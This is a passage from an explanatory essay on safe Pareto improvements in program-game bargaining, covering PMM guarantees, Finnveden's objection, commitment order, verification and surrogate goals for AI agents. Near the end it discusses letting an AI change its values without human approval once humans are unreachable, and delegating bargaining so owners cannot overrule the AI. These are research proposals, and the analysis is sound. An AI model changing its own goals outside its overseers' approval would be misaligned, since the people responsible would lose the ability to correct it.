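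The theorem also shares a weakness with the earlier result on renegotiation. It shows only that a player expects to do at least as well by extending its set, so DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses the larger set. A similar proof would show that player 1 can safely add its favourite outcome, (3, 1), and stop there. If both players did that, they would again get (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who has added only its favourite outcome can still extend that program by its PMP and expect to do no worse. A player that prefers the larger set when payoffs are equal will therefore add the PMP too.

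The next table gives player 1's payoff from some of the sets it might announce after a clash, with player 2's set fixed in each column. The last row shows one way to be as compliant as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only (1, 3) | Player 2 accepts its PMP | Player 2 accepts its PMP and (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Its PMP | 0 | 1 | 3 |
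| Every improvement on the clash | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3, depending on sel |

The PMP does at least as well as holding out for (3, 1) in every column, and better in the middle one. It doesn't help against a player 2 that accepts only (1, 3), since that outcome gives player 2 more than player 1's PMP allows. A compliant player 1 would get 1 against that player 2, but in the last column its payoff would depend on the selection function. Each player therefore has its own reason to extend its set, but neither can secure the floor of (1, 1) alone.

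Proposition 4 puts the result in terms of SPIs. Suppose that the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold, and that each player builds an Algorithm 2 program on its default, with a set that includes its PMP of the outcome they would otherwise reach. The transformation from the defaults to these programs is then an SPI, and for any defaults p,

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ max(Uᵢ(p), mᵢ) for each player i.

The earlier SPI, built from Algorithm 1, required both players to use the same renegotiation function. Here player 1 can offer everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1) while player 2 offers everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and neither has to guess what the other will propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a partial solution to the selection problem, because the players may still fail to agree on anything better than (1, 1).

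### Agreeing on the selection function

Both programs must still use the same selection function, and the players might also disagree about which one to use. Suppose both sets contain (3, 1) and (1, 3). One selection function would return (3, 1) and another (1, 3), so the players' disagreement about slots seems to recur as a disagreement about selection functions.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the choice of selection function doesn't limit which outcomes the players can reach. Suppose that under one selection function, sel, the players' sets lead to outcome x. Each player could replace its set function with one that announces only x in the same circumstances. The overlap would then contain only x, so any other selection function, sel′, would have to return it. So the players can translate any pair of set functions written for sel into a pair that gives the same result under sel′.

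If a function favours player 1, player 2 can try to make up for it by being more careful about what it accepts. For example, it might accept (3, 1) only from a player 1 that refuses (1, 3). Player 1 could do the same under a function that favours player 2. Whichever function they use, the players still have to bargain over how to share the gains above the PMM, and they do this by choosing their sets.

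The paper describes a procedure for agreeing on a selection function. Each player submits a program that contains a separate instance of Algorithm 2 for every possible function, all with the same default. At the same time, one arbitrarily chosen player names a function, and the others then take turns naming one. If they all name the same function, the matching instances run; otherwise, the defaults run. Given the translation, DiGiovanni and colleagues think players can reasonably expect the same distribution of outcomes under every function. If they do, the other players have no reason to reject the function already named.

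The players still face a pure coordination problem, in which they need to make the same choice but don't mind which, as when drivers decide which side of the road to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare it to choosing a programming language, which players must also do before their programs can check each other's code. A developer loses nothing by following a published standard for such a choice, whereas a standard requiring everyone to meet at slot 1 would leave player 2 two units worse off every time.

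However, the translation does not fully support this conclusion. It changes both players' set functions together, and it shows that the players could reach the same outcomes under another selection function, not that they would. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will announce the same broad set under any selection function, player 1 has good reason to insist on one that favours player 1. The players' indifference therefore also depends on their believing that counterparts adjust their sets to the selection function in use. This is plausible if the counterparts plan carefully, but less so if they copy a standard set without much thought.

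The order of moves helps even if that belief is wrong. Both programs are already fixed when player 2 responds to the function player 1 has named. Accepting the function can't leave player 2 worse off than rejecting it, because Algorithm 2 never returns anything worse than the default outcome. Player 2 could gain from rejecting it only by having committed beforehand to reject every function except its favourite, in the hope that player 1 would name that one, which is the same gamble as "always slot 2". But player 2 could win at most a better share of what lies above the PMM, and it could try for that through its set without risking the whole improvement.

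## Why the guarantee stops at each player's worst efficient outcome

In the Scheduling Game, players who add their Pareto meet projections (PMPs) are each guaranteed a payoff of at least 1. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each of them 2 on average. Either player could add the coin toss to its set, but it may then lose the outcome it likes best.

### What a more generous offer costs

Suppose the players' defaults conflict, giving payoffs of (0, 0), and player 1 is deciding whether to accept the coin toss in addition to its PMP. Player 2 accepts slot 3 and the coin toss, and may also accept slot 1, player 1's favourite.

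| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts slot 1 too | Player 2 refuses slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its PMP | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Its PMP and the coin toss | 3, 1 or 2, 2, depending on sel | 2, 2 |

If player 1 offers only its PMP, player 2 gets 1 whether or not it accepts slot 1. If player 1 adds the coin toss, player 2 can guarantee itself 2 by refusing slot 1, but might get only 1 by accepting it. This is why DiGiovanni and colleagues don't extend their no-punishment assumption to sets larger than the PMP.

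Player 1 can't avoid the problem by making the offer conditional on player 2's program. It could add the coin toss only against counterparts that refuse slot 1, but refusing slot 1 would then earn player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will accept slot 1 with probability y if player 1 offers only its PMP, and will always refuse slot 1 if the coin toss is on offer. Player 1 then expects 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y from its PMP and 2 from the larger set, so it offers only its PMP if y is above one half. If both players are this optimistic, both offer only their PMPs and they meet at slot 3, where each gets half of what the coin toss would have given.

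A less optimistic player should offer more. If y is 20%, for example, adding the coin toss raises player 1's expected payoff from 1.4 to 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues write that a player won't want to go beyond its PMP if it thinks the selection function might not select its favourite outcome. This claim is too strong as a general rule, but their formal result requires only that there are some beliefs under which players stop there.

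*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes how such beliefs could arise between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that may go to war over a territory. Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will propose Aliceland's favourite division as the fallback outcome. That proposal would make sense for Bobbesia if it expected its own aggressive demand to usually succeed, and expected Aliceland to insist on that fallback whenever the demand failed. Aliceland's best plan is then to propose its own favourite division and reject everything else.

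### More rounds need not help

After reaching slot 3, the players could treat it as a new default and renegotiate again. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that repeat Algorithm 2 for K rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. If every round had to make both players better off, one might expect them to end well above the Pareto meet minimum (PMM).

Proposition 5 shows that players may end up barely above their PMM payoffs. It covers games that are not zero-sum, in which no two players can get their highest payoffs at once and the players can reach a continuous range of payoffs, including everything between the PMM and the efficient outcomes. For any number of rounds and any Δ > 0, such a game has a subjective equilibrium in which every round is a strict improvement but no player finishes more than Δ above its PMM payoff. The players' beliefs in this equilibrium satisfy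 the assumptions of Theorem 3, which guarantees the PMM.

The Scheduling Game with ten rounds and a margin of 0.1 is a simplified example. Player 1 believes that player 2 will accept any improvement that gives both players at least their PMM payoffs, up to a limit on player 1's payoff. Player 1 expects this limit to rise by 0.19 a round, from 1.19 in round 1 to 2.9 in round 10. Player 1 sets a similar limit on player 2's payoff, but raises it by only 0.01 a round, from 1.01 to 1.1. Player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1 and uses the same strategy.

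| Round | Result player 1 expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19, 1.01 | 1.01, 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.38, 1.02 | 1.02, 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.95, 1.05 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.9, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Given its beliefs, player 1 can get at most 2.9, and its small concessions are enough to get that. A higher limit for player 2 could only hurt player 1, because the selection function might then choose something like the coin toss. So each player's strategy is optimal given its own beliefs, and ten successful rounds have added 0.1 to each payoff. Smaller concessions would leave the players closer to (1, 1). The published proof adds a small chance that the counterpart's limit rises to the player's highest payoff.

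The beliefs also pass the test for punishment. Player 1 thinks that player 2's limits don't depend on player 1's offers, so it has no reason to fear that player 2 will withdraw anything in response to player 1's PMP.

Proposition 5 shows that the assumptions of Theorem 3 alone can't guarantee players noticeably more than the PMM, even with extra rounds. It doesn't imply that players will end up near the PMM. Each player in the example expects 2.9 and gets 1.1, and players who had been through this before would probably revise their beliefs. A better guarantee would have to rule out beliefs like these. Alternatively, the players could agree on a rule for dividing what lies above the PMM. A writer known as Diffractor proposed a bargaining solution in 2022 that uses the PMM as the disagreement point, but the 2024 post points out that this leaves open how agents would coordinate on it.

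### What the guarantee is worth

If two players are dividing 100 units and any division is possible, giving everything to one of them is efficient. The PMM is therefore (0, 0), so neither player is guaranteed any share of the 100 units. DiGiovanni describes the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if that agent had fully conceded to the others' demands. Its value depends mostly on how bad a clash would otherwise be.

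The table compares five cases. The payoffs for the doomsday device and the shared standard are invented.

| Situation | Payoffs from a clash | PMM | What the guarantee adds for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 units, with a doomsday device | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, 0 | 1,000 |
| Dividing 100 units, with a destructive war | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50 |
| Dividing 100 units, with a limited war | 40, 20 | 0, 0 | Nothing |
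| The Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two firms choosing a shared standard | 0, 0 | 8, 8 | 8 |

Setting off the doomsday device leaves each player 1,050 units worse off than an even split would, and the guarantee removes about 95% of that loss. It removes half of the loss from the destructive war. In both cases each player would rather concede everything than fight, so the guarantee rules out the fight.

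In the limited war from the example of simulated conflict, fighting costs each side 20. Both countries expect more from this war than from conceding everything, so they are already above the PMM. Their projections of the war's payoffs meet at (40, 20), which is no improvement on the war itself. A simulated war would give them 60 and 40, but the theorem doesn't show that they would agree to one. The guarantee can therefore fail to prevent a war that wastes 40 units.

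The PMM is high when each player still does well under the other's favourite outcome. Suppose each firm would earn 10 if both adopted its own standard, 8 if both adopted the other's, and nothing if they chose different ones. The guarantee secures 8 for each firm, or 16 of the 18 units available, so the firms can lose little by disagreeing over the rest. But when the players' interests are almost entirely opposed, as in dividing a fixed sum, nearly all of the gains from agreement lie above the PMM.

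### Earlier routes to the same payoffs

Rabin's guarantee for players who talk before a game holds in what he calls a negotiated equilibrium, but not under his weaker concept, negotiated rationalizability, which allows players to be wrong about each other's strategies. A player heading for less than its PMM payoff could do better by giving in to its counterpart's favourite outcome. It can see this if it knows its counterpart's strategy, but if it wrongly expects its counterpart to back down, it may hold out until the talks fail. The economist Vasco Santos found similar results for players who take turns making announcements, so Rabin's results don't depend on the players speaking at the same time.

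DiGiovanni and colleagues allow players to be wrong about each other, as in negotiated rationalizability, and still get a guarantee like the one for negotiated equilibrium. Player 1 can bind itself to accept slot 3 after a clash while still demanding slot 1, so it doesn't have to know whether player 2 will yield. But it must be certain that player 2 won't punish the offer.

The basic idea of Yudkowsky's procedure is that an agent shouldn't let its counterpart get more than the agent considers fair, even if this means settling for an inefficient outcome. Suppose player 1 thinks (2.5, 1.5) is the fair result in the Scheduling Game, and player 2 thinks (1.5, 2.5) is. Player 1 lets player 2 have at most 1.5, and player 2 sets the same limit for player 1, so they settle on (1.5, 1.5). If player 2 claimed that only (1, 3) was fair, they would settle on (1, 1.5). Player 2 would gain nothing by exaggerating,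 and player 1 would lose half a unit.

If each player considers only its own favourite slot fair, they settle on (1, 1), the PMM. Neither player can do worse than that if both follow the procedure, because any efficient outcome that a player considers fair gives the other player at least its own PMM payoff. Two players with more moderate views do better than if they had offered only their PMPs. But the procedure doesn't explain why a player that cares only about its own payoff would offer the other 1.5 rather than 1.

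DiGiovanni connects the two approaches through the incentives they create. The counterpart gains nothing by refusing if the fallback is no better for it than conceding everything. In the Scheduling Game, player 2 gets 1 whether it yields to a demand for slot 1 or refuses and gets the fallback at slot 3. If the fallback were the coin toss, player 2 would get 2 by refusing. The PMM is the most generous fallback that doesn't favour refusal. However, it also gives player 2 no reason to yield, since player 2 gets 1 either way.

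### The flaw in Algorithm 2

Lukas Finnveden bases his objection to Algorithm 2 on this weakness. As DiGiovanni reports the objection, a program extended by its PMP offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of renegotiation program, so the counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

Player 1's original program accepts slot 1 and the lottery worth (2.4, 0.8), and player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3. Player 2 must decide whether to accept the lottery as well.

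| | Player 1's original program | Player 1's extended program |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 accepts the lottery | 2.4, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| Player 2 refuses the lottery | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 loses 0.8 by refusing the lottery against the original program, but gains 0.2 by refusing it against the extended program, in which case player 1 loses 1.4. A player 2 that reads player 1's code therefore does better if it accepts the lottery in the first case and refuses it in the second. Assumption 8(ii) requires player 1 to be certain that player 2 won't do this.

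The incentive arises because the extended program adds the PMP of the outcome it would otherwise have reached, and player 2 influences that outcome. If player 2 refuses the lottery, the outcome becomes a clash, and player 1 then offers slot 3. The original defence of the assumption doesn't rule this out, because player 2 can change its set, and the defence shows only that adding the PMP never benefits player 2 at player 1's expense when player 2's set is fixed.

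Player 2 could gain the same 0.2 without hurting player 1 by extending its own set, and they would then settle on (2.4, 1). So player 2 doesn't need to punish player 1's extension, but nothing deters it from doing so. If it also sees some chance that refusing will get it slot 2, it has a reason to refuse.

Theorem 3 is still valid because it assumes that counterparts don't punish the extension, but the objection weakens the case for that assumption. Suppose player 1 thinks that extending its program will turn a clash into a meeting at slot 3 with probability v, and will make player 2 withdraw the lottery with probability w. The extension then changes player 1's expected payoff by v − 1.4w, so it is worthwhile only if v is greater than 1.4w.

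The proposed repair is for player 1 to add its PMP only if player 2 doesn't respond by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. Player 1's program can read player 2's set function, so it could compute player 2's set for both the original program and the extended one. If the lottery appeared only in the set for the original program, player 1 would withhold slot 3. Player 2 would then get 0 by refusing the lottery, so it would do better to accept.

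DiGiovanni says this repair looks straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. One difficulty is that player 2's program may contain the same kind of condition. Each program's offer would then depend on how the other responds to that offer, and a proof would have to show that the two conditions always produce a definite result. Without such a proof, the argument that each player would choose to secure the PMM is incomplete.

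The repair also wouldn't detect a player 2 that refuses the lottery from everyone because it expects most counterparts to offer the fallback. Player 2's set would be the same in both calculations, so player 1 would offer slot 3 and get 1, although it might have got 2.4 if player 2 had never heard of PMPs. Player 1 would still be right to make the offer, since withholding it would leave both with nothing.

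## Who commits first, and what can be checked

The proof that a player can safely add a renegotiation clause compares two programs for player 1 against one fixed program for player 2. This is the right comparison if the players submit their programs at the same time. But if player 2 reads player 1's program before writing its own, the clause may change what player 2 writes.

### The Scheduling Game in two stages

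Suppose player 1 publishes a program that it can't withdraw, and player 2 reads it before choosing. Player 1 can publish just "always slot 1" or add a clause that replaces a missed meeting with something better. The table covers three replacements: a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, a meeting at slot 3, and a lottery with a 90% chance of slot 3 and a 10% chance of no meeting. Player 2 can yield by picking slot 1, or insist on slot 2 and add the clause that matches player 1's.

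| Player 1 publishes | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 1" | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The same, with the coin toss | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The same, with slot 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The same, with the 90% lottery | 3, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Within each column, adding a clause never lowers player 1's payoff. But player 2 now sees the row before choosing the column. Player 2 yields to the bare program, so player 1 gets 3. If the program includes the coin toss, player 2 insists, and player 1 gets only 2. With slot 3, player 1 gets 3 or 1, depending on how player 2 breaks the tie.

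Let s(p) be the program that player 2 writes after reading p, and let R₁ be p₁ with the clause added. A player that commits first needs to know whether

U₁(R₁, s(R₁)) ≥ U₁(p₁, s(p₁)).

The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues doesn't settle this, because s(R₁) and s(p₁) may be different programs. The no-punishment assumption doesn't settle it either, because it limits how any one program responds to R₁ and p₁ but doesn't restrict which program player 2 writes.

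When the players submit simultaneously, the template in Algorithm 1 limits what player 2 can gain. A program that yields to p₁ but stands firm against R₁ doesn't fit the template, so it never gets the fallback outcome. A player 2 that has already read R₁ doesn't need such a program, because it can take "always slot 2" as its default and add the matching clause. The result is exactly the program a stubborn player 2 would have written, so R₁ can't detect from it that player 2 would have yielded to p₁.

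The argument works again if player 1 can assume that player 2 will respond to R₁ with either the program it would have written in response to p₁ or that same program with a clause added. Player 1 then gets at least what it would have earned by using p₁. This assumption amounts to participation independence for player 2, which no longer holds automatically.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the fallback. Player 2 has a reason to violate it if the fallback is the coin toss, but not if it is the 90% lottery, because insisting would then lower player 2's payoff by 0.1. Suppose 10% of possible counterparts would insist on slot 2 whatever they read, and would also include a matching clause. Player 1 then averages 2.7 with the bare program, 2 with the coin toss and 2.79 with the lottery. A player that commits first may therefore still prefer to include a clause if the fallback is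 slightly worse for its counterpart than giving in, although some clashes would still end without a meeting.

DiGiovanni reports in the agenda that researchers have found, in unpublished work, that the core argument for the incentive results doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but that they still need to check this more precisely because the order of commitments intuitively changes the incentives. Without a published proof, it is hard to know what assumptions replace simultaneity. The coin-toss example shows that some restriction is needed, either on the fallback or on how the second player chooses its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues list sequential play as an open problem, partly because the first player's choice could also signal private information.

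The second player has an easier decision. If player 1 has published a program with a clause, player 2 can see exactly what it would gain by adding a matching clause. But if player 1 has published the program without the clause, nothing player 2 adds has any effect. DiGiovanni therefore warns that if SPIs are harder to motivate when one agent moves first, an agent that wants one could lose the chance by committing too late.

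### Commitments made in steps

Real agents may not fit either version of the game, since they could commit gradually and decide when to look at each other's commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for this by dropping the assumptions that agents commit simultaneously and can read each other's source code.

The model divides the interaction between two AI agents, Alice and Bob, at time T, the first moment when both know which single program each has committed to. After T, they bargain, and their programs can still make strategic decisions. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise hold out for at least 50%.

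At any time before T, each agent can do three things. It can commit to constraints on its eventual program, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close an information channel through which it learns of the other's commitments. Or it can prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to commit.

The original program game is the case where both agents commit to complete programs with their channels closed. In the two-stage game, player 2 leaves its channel open, but it may have reason to close it. Publishing "always slot 1" works because player 2 reads it and gives way. If player 2 can show that its channel is closed, player 1 can no longer count on player 2 giving way. DiGiovanni describes Alice showing that her channel is closed while she works out how to commit to a sophisticated program, so that Bob sees no point in committing to a high demand in the meantime.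 Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and they then risk committing to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni later added to the model the possibility that a program might also respond to whether the other agent inspected it before committing to its own. In the two-stage game, player 1 could offer the coin toss only if player 2 had committed without looking at player 1's program. A player 2 that looked would then get 0 by insisting and 1 by yielding, so player 1 could include the clause without losing its 3. This only works if player 1 can tell whether player 2 looked. It also rewards player 2 for committing blind, and it doesn't protect against a clash if player 2 looks and insists anyway.

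Agents can also choose the order of their own commitments. The model's examples include software that keeps an agent's basic demands separate from the renegotiation clause wrapped around them, so the agent could fix either part first. If it announces the clause first, its counterpart learns that conflict will be less harmful before choosing its own demands. If it fixes its demands first but already plans to add the clause, it may set those demands too high. The counterpart can't tell from the finished program which part was fixed first.

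### What a participant cannot observe

In the program game, a player can run its counterpart's program on inputs that nobody submitted. DiGiovanni calls this verifying logical counterfactuals and counts it among the assumptions behind the incentive results. This ability matters because exploitation is a difference between what an agent does and what it would otherwise have done.

In the earlier bargain over 100 units, A may ask for 50 or 80, and B decides whether to join an SPI. A could be steady or opportunistic.

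| | A's demand if B joins | A's demand if B opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Steady A | 80 | 80 |
| Opportunistic A | 80 | 50 |

The steady A satisfies participation independence, while the opportunistic A exploits B's willingness to join. If B joins, A demands 80 whether it is steady or opportunistic, but B gains from joining only if A is steady.

A court or an observer can enforce promises that are verifiable afterwards, but waiting doesn't solve the problem here, because the record of a bargain contains only the demand that A actually made. A's dealings with other counterparts are some evidence, but agents that refused may differ from those that joined in ways that explain the difference in A's demands.

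Still, an imperfect check may be enough for B, which only needs to think the chance that A is steady is above the earlier threshold of 5/12, or about 42%. Suppose B initially puts that chance at 30%, then runs a test that every steady A passes and half of opportunistic As fail. If A passes, the chance that it is steady rises to about 46%, and B should join. With these figures, any test that every steady A passes and more than 40% of opportunistic As fail would do. However, an opportunistic A that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, and B would need a better test if exploitation harmed it more. Such checks also don't meet the requirement in the formal results that players be certain nobody will punish them for participating.

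A could make B's task easier by building its system so that the part that sets demands never receives information about whether B participates. Algorithm 1 works this way, and the three-step method for surrogate goals hides information in a similar way. B can then check how information flows through the system, which may be simpler than predicting what the system would do with different information.

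But A's developers may have chosen the part that sets demands after learning that B would join, as player 2 did in the two-stage game. To rule this out, B needs evidence that they chose it earlier. Even that evidence wouldn't establish foreknowledge independence if the developers had expected B to join.

### Can a visible change of goals replace the check?

DiGiovanni raises the possibility that a surrogate goal could avoid these checks. An AI's developers would give it the new goal and delegate the bargaining to it completely, and counterparts would only have to verify that its goals had changed. If the AI minds a threat to the surrogate goal as much as one to its original goal, it has no motive to bargain harder when the surrogate is threatened. A counterpart could infer from the AI's goals how it would have behaved.

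An example shows what the counterpart would have to verify. A rival demands 30 units from a firm and threatens an advertising campaign that would cost the firm 50. The firm's AI has a surrogate goal of preventing the rival from burning money, so the rival threatens to burn money instead.

| Who decides for the firm | Loss from paying | Loss if the rival burns the money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, by its new goals | 30 | 50 |
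| The owner | 30 | 0 |

The AI pays, just as it would have paid to avoid the campaign, but only if it counts the burning as a loss of more than 30. If the developers instilled the goal too weakly and the AI counts the burning as a loss of 25, it refuses. The rival therefore has to measure how strong the goal is compared with everything else the AI wants, and the AI's ordinary behaviour provides little evidence of this.

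The rival must also check that the owner can't interfere. An owner who can overrule the AI will do so, because the owner loses nothing by refusing. Delegation therefore has to be complete, with no earlier instruction telling the AI never to pay. The rival may be able to find a goal by inspecting a network, but proving that no hidden instruction exists anywhere in the firm's systems is harder. Complete delegation also means letting the AI give up 30 units to prevent something the owner doesn't care about, which the people in charge might not accept in a dispute between states.

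Finally, the owner might have picked an unusually stubborn AI because it was going to have a surrogate goal, as Kovařík feared. Inspecting the AI's goals doesn't reveal which AI the owner would otherwise have used. The firm could reduce this worry by starting from a model that many others already use. The rival could then compare how that model responds to the advertising threat with how the modified version responds to the surrogate threat. Since both systems exist, the rival wouldn't have to guess how a hypothetical one would respond.

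The suggestion therefore makes part of the problem easier. Instead of asking how an agent would have bargained, others can ask about the goals and authority of a system they may be able to inspect. But they still need evidence about what the owner decided before handing over control.

### Why the surrogate goal may have to come first

Suppose the owner plans to give the AI its surrogate goal but sets the firm's policy on threats first. The owner expects the rival to threaten to burn money, which would cost the firm nothing, so the owner orders the AI never to pay in response to such threats. Once the AI has the surrogate goal, it would rather pay, but the order binds it. The rival gains nothing from threatening to burn money, so it goes back to threatening the advertising campaign.

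If the AI had adopted the goal first and then set the policy, it would have weighed a loss of 50 against a payment of 30. The owner had no such stake in the threats when giving the order. Oesterheld advises adopting surrogate goals first, which would prevent this kind of case. DiGiovanni considers that advice arguable, but more likely to be right if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence.

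The problem comes from the owner anticipating the surrogate goal, as well as from the order of the steps. An owner who set the policy before hearing of surrogate goals would have expected threats against the firm's real interests and had good reason to take them seriously. The AI could later apply the same policy to surrogate threats, and the rival would have no cause for complaint. But the rival can't easily find out what the owner foresaw, especially once surrogate goals are widely known. If the owner adopts the surrogate goal first, the rival doesn't need to find out.

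### Losing the incentive and losing the ability

The firm's order never to pay is an example of what DiGiovanni calls incentive lock-out. The AI can still adopt a surrogate goal, and the rival can still redirect its threats, but the firm's earlier order has removed the rival's reason to redirect them. Publishing a bare demand before a willing counterpart can respond may have a similar effect.

Implementation lock-out is the loss of the ability to implement a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni imagines developers who try to prevent misalignment by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI couldn't adopt one even if it and all its counterparts would benefit. The developers could have added an exception for surrogate goals when humans can't be consulted, which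 DiGiovanni thinks would carry minimal misalignment risk.

That exception would preserve the AI's ability to adopt a surrogate goal, but perhaps not its incentive to do so. It would apply only after the AI had lost contact with humans, and by then the AI would probably have made other bargaining commitments. If an AI has to adopt surrogate goals before making those commitments, the exception would apply too late. An AI that could ask for approval before it bargained with anyone would be in a better position.

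The two risks can call for opposite policies. Developers should avoid irreversible decisions to preserve the ability to use an SPI, but they may have to make one particular decision early to preserve the incentive. One of the partial commitments in DiGiovanni's bargaining model could serve both purposes. An agent could delegate its remaining bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal and leave the successor free to work out its demands later.

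In the agenda, DiGiovanni mostly asks AI companies to keep SPIs possible, arguing that this is less controversial than asking them to adopt SPIs soon. The drawback, which DiGiovanni acknowledges, is that conflict might break out before anyone has used an SPI. DiGiovanni also proposes collecting scenarios in which early choices rule out SPIs and, ideally, turning them into a short checklist of risk factors for developers and AI systems, but notes that a checklist would do little about a general race to make commitments first.

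The agenda also plans tests of whether current models endorse commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them. The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems. Training models to avoid these failures could also have harmful side effects on their bargaining in general, so the tests focus on narrow errors.

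The plans for 2027, which DiGiovanni published on 20 November 2026, keep the distinction between ability and incentive. The first aim is for the transformative AI systems the researchers can influence to implement SPIs, and the second is for the agents those systems bargain with to be willing to take part. Early commitments could prevent the first by making SPIs impossible to implement. The second is at risk if incentives depend on the order of earlier choices, as they may with surrogate goals.

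DiGiovanni expects AI systems to be better placed than today's researchers to implement SPIs, mainly because they will be better at making commitments. That is a reason to leave most of the design to them. But DiGiovanni thinks both risks will be greater if leading AI companies pay little attention to SPIs, or if AI systems don't become especially good at reasoning about them. Even a system that understands SPIs well may be unable to give its counterparts a reason to join one if it inherits a fixed bargaining policy.
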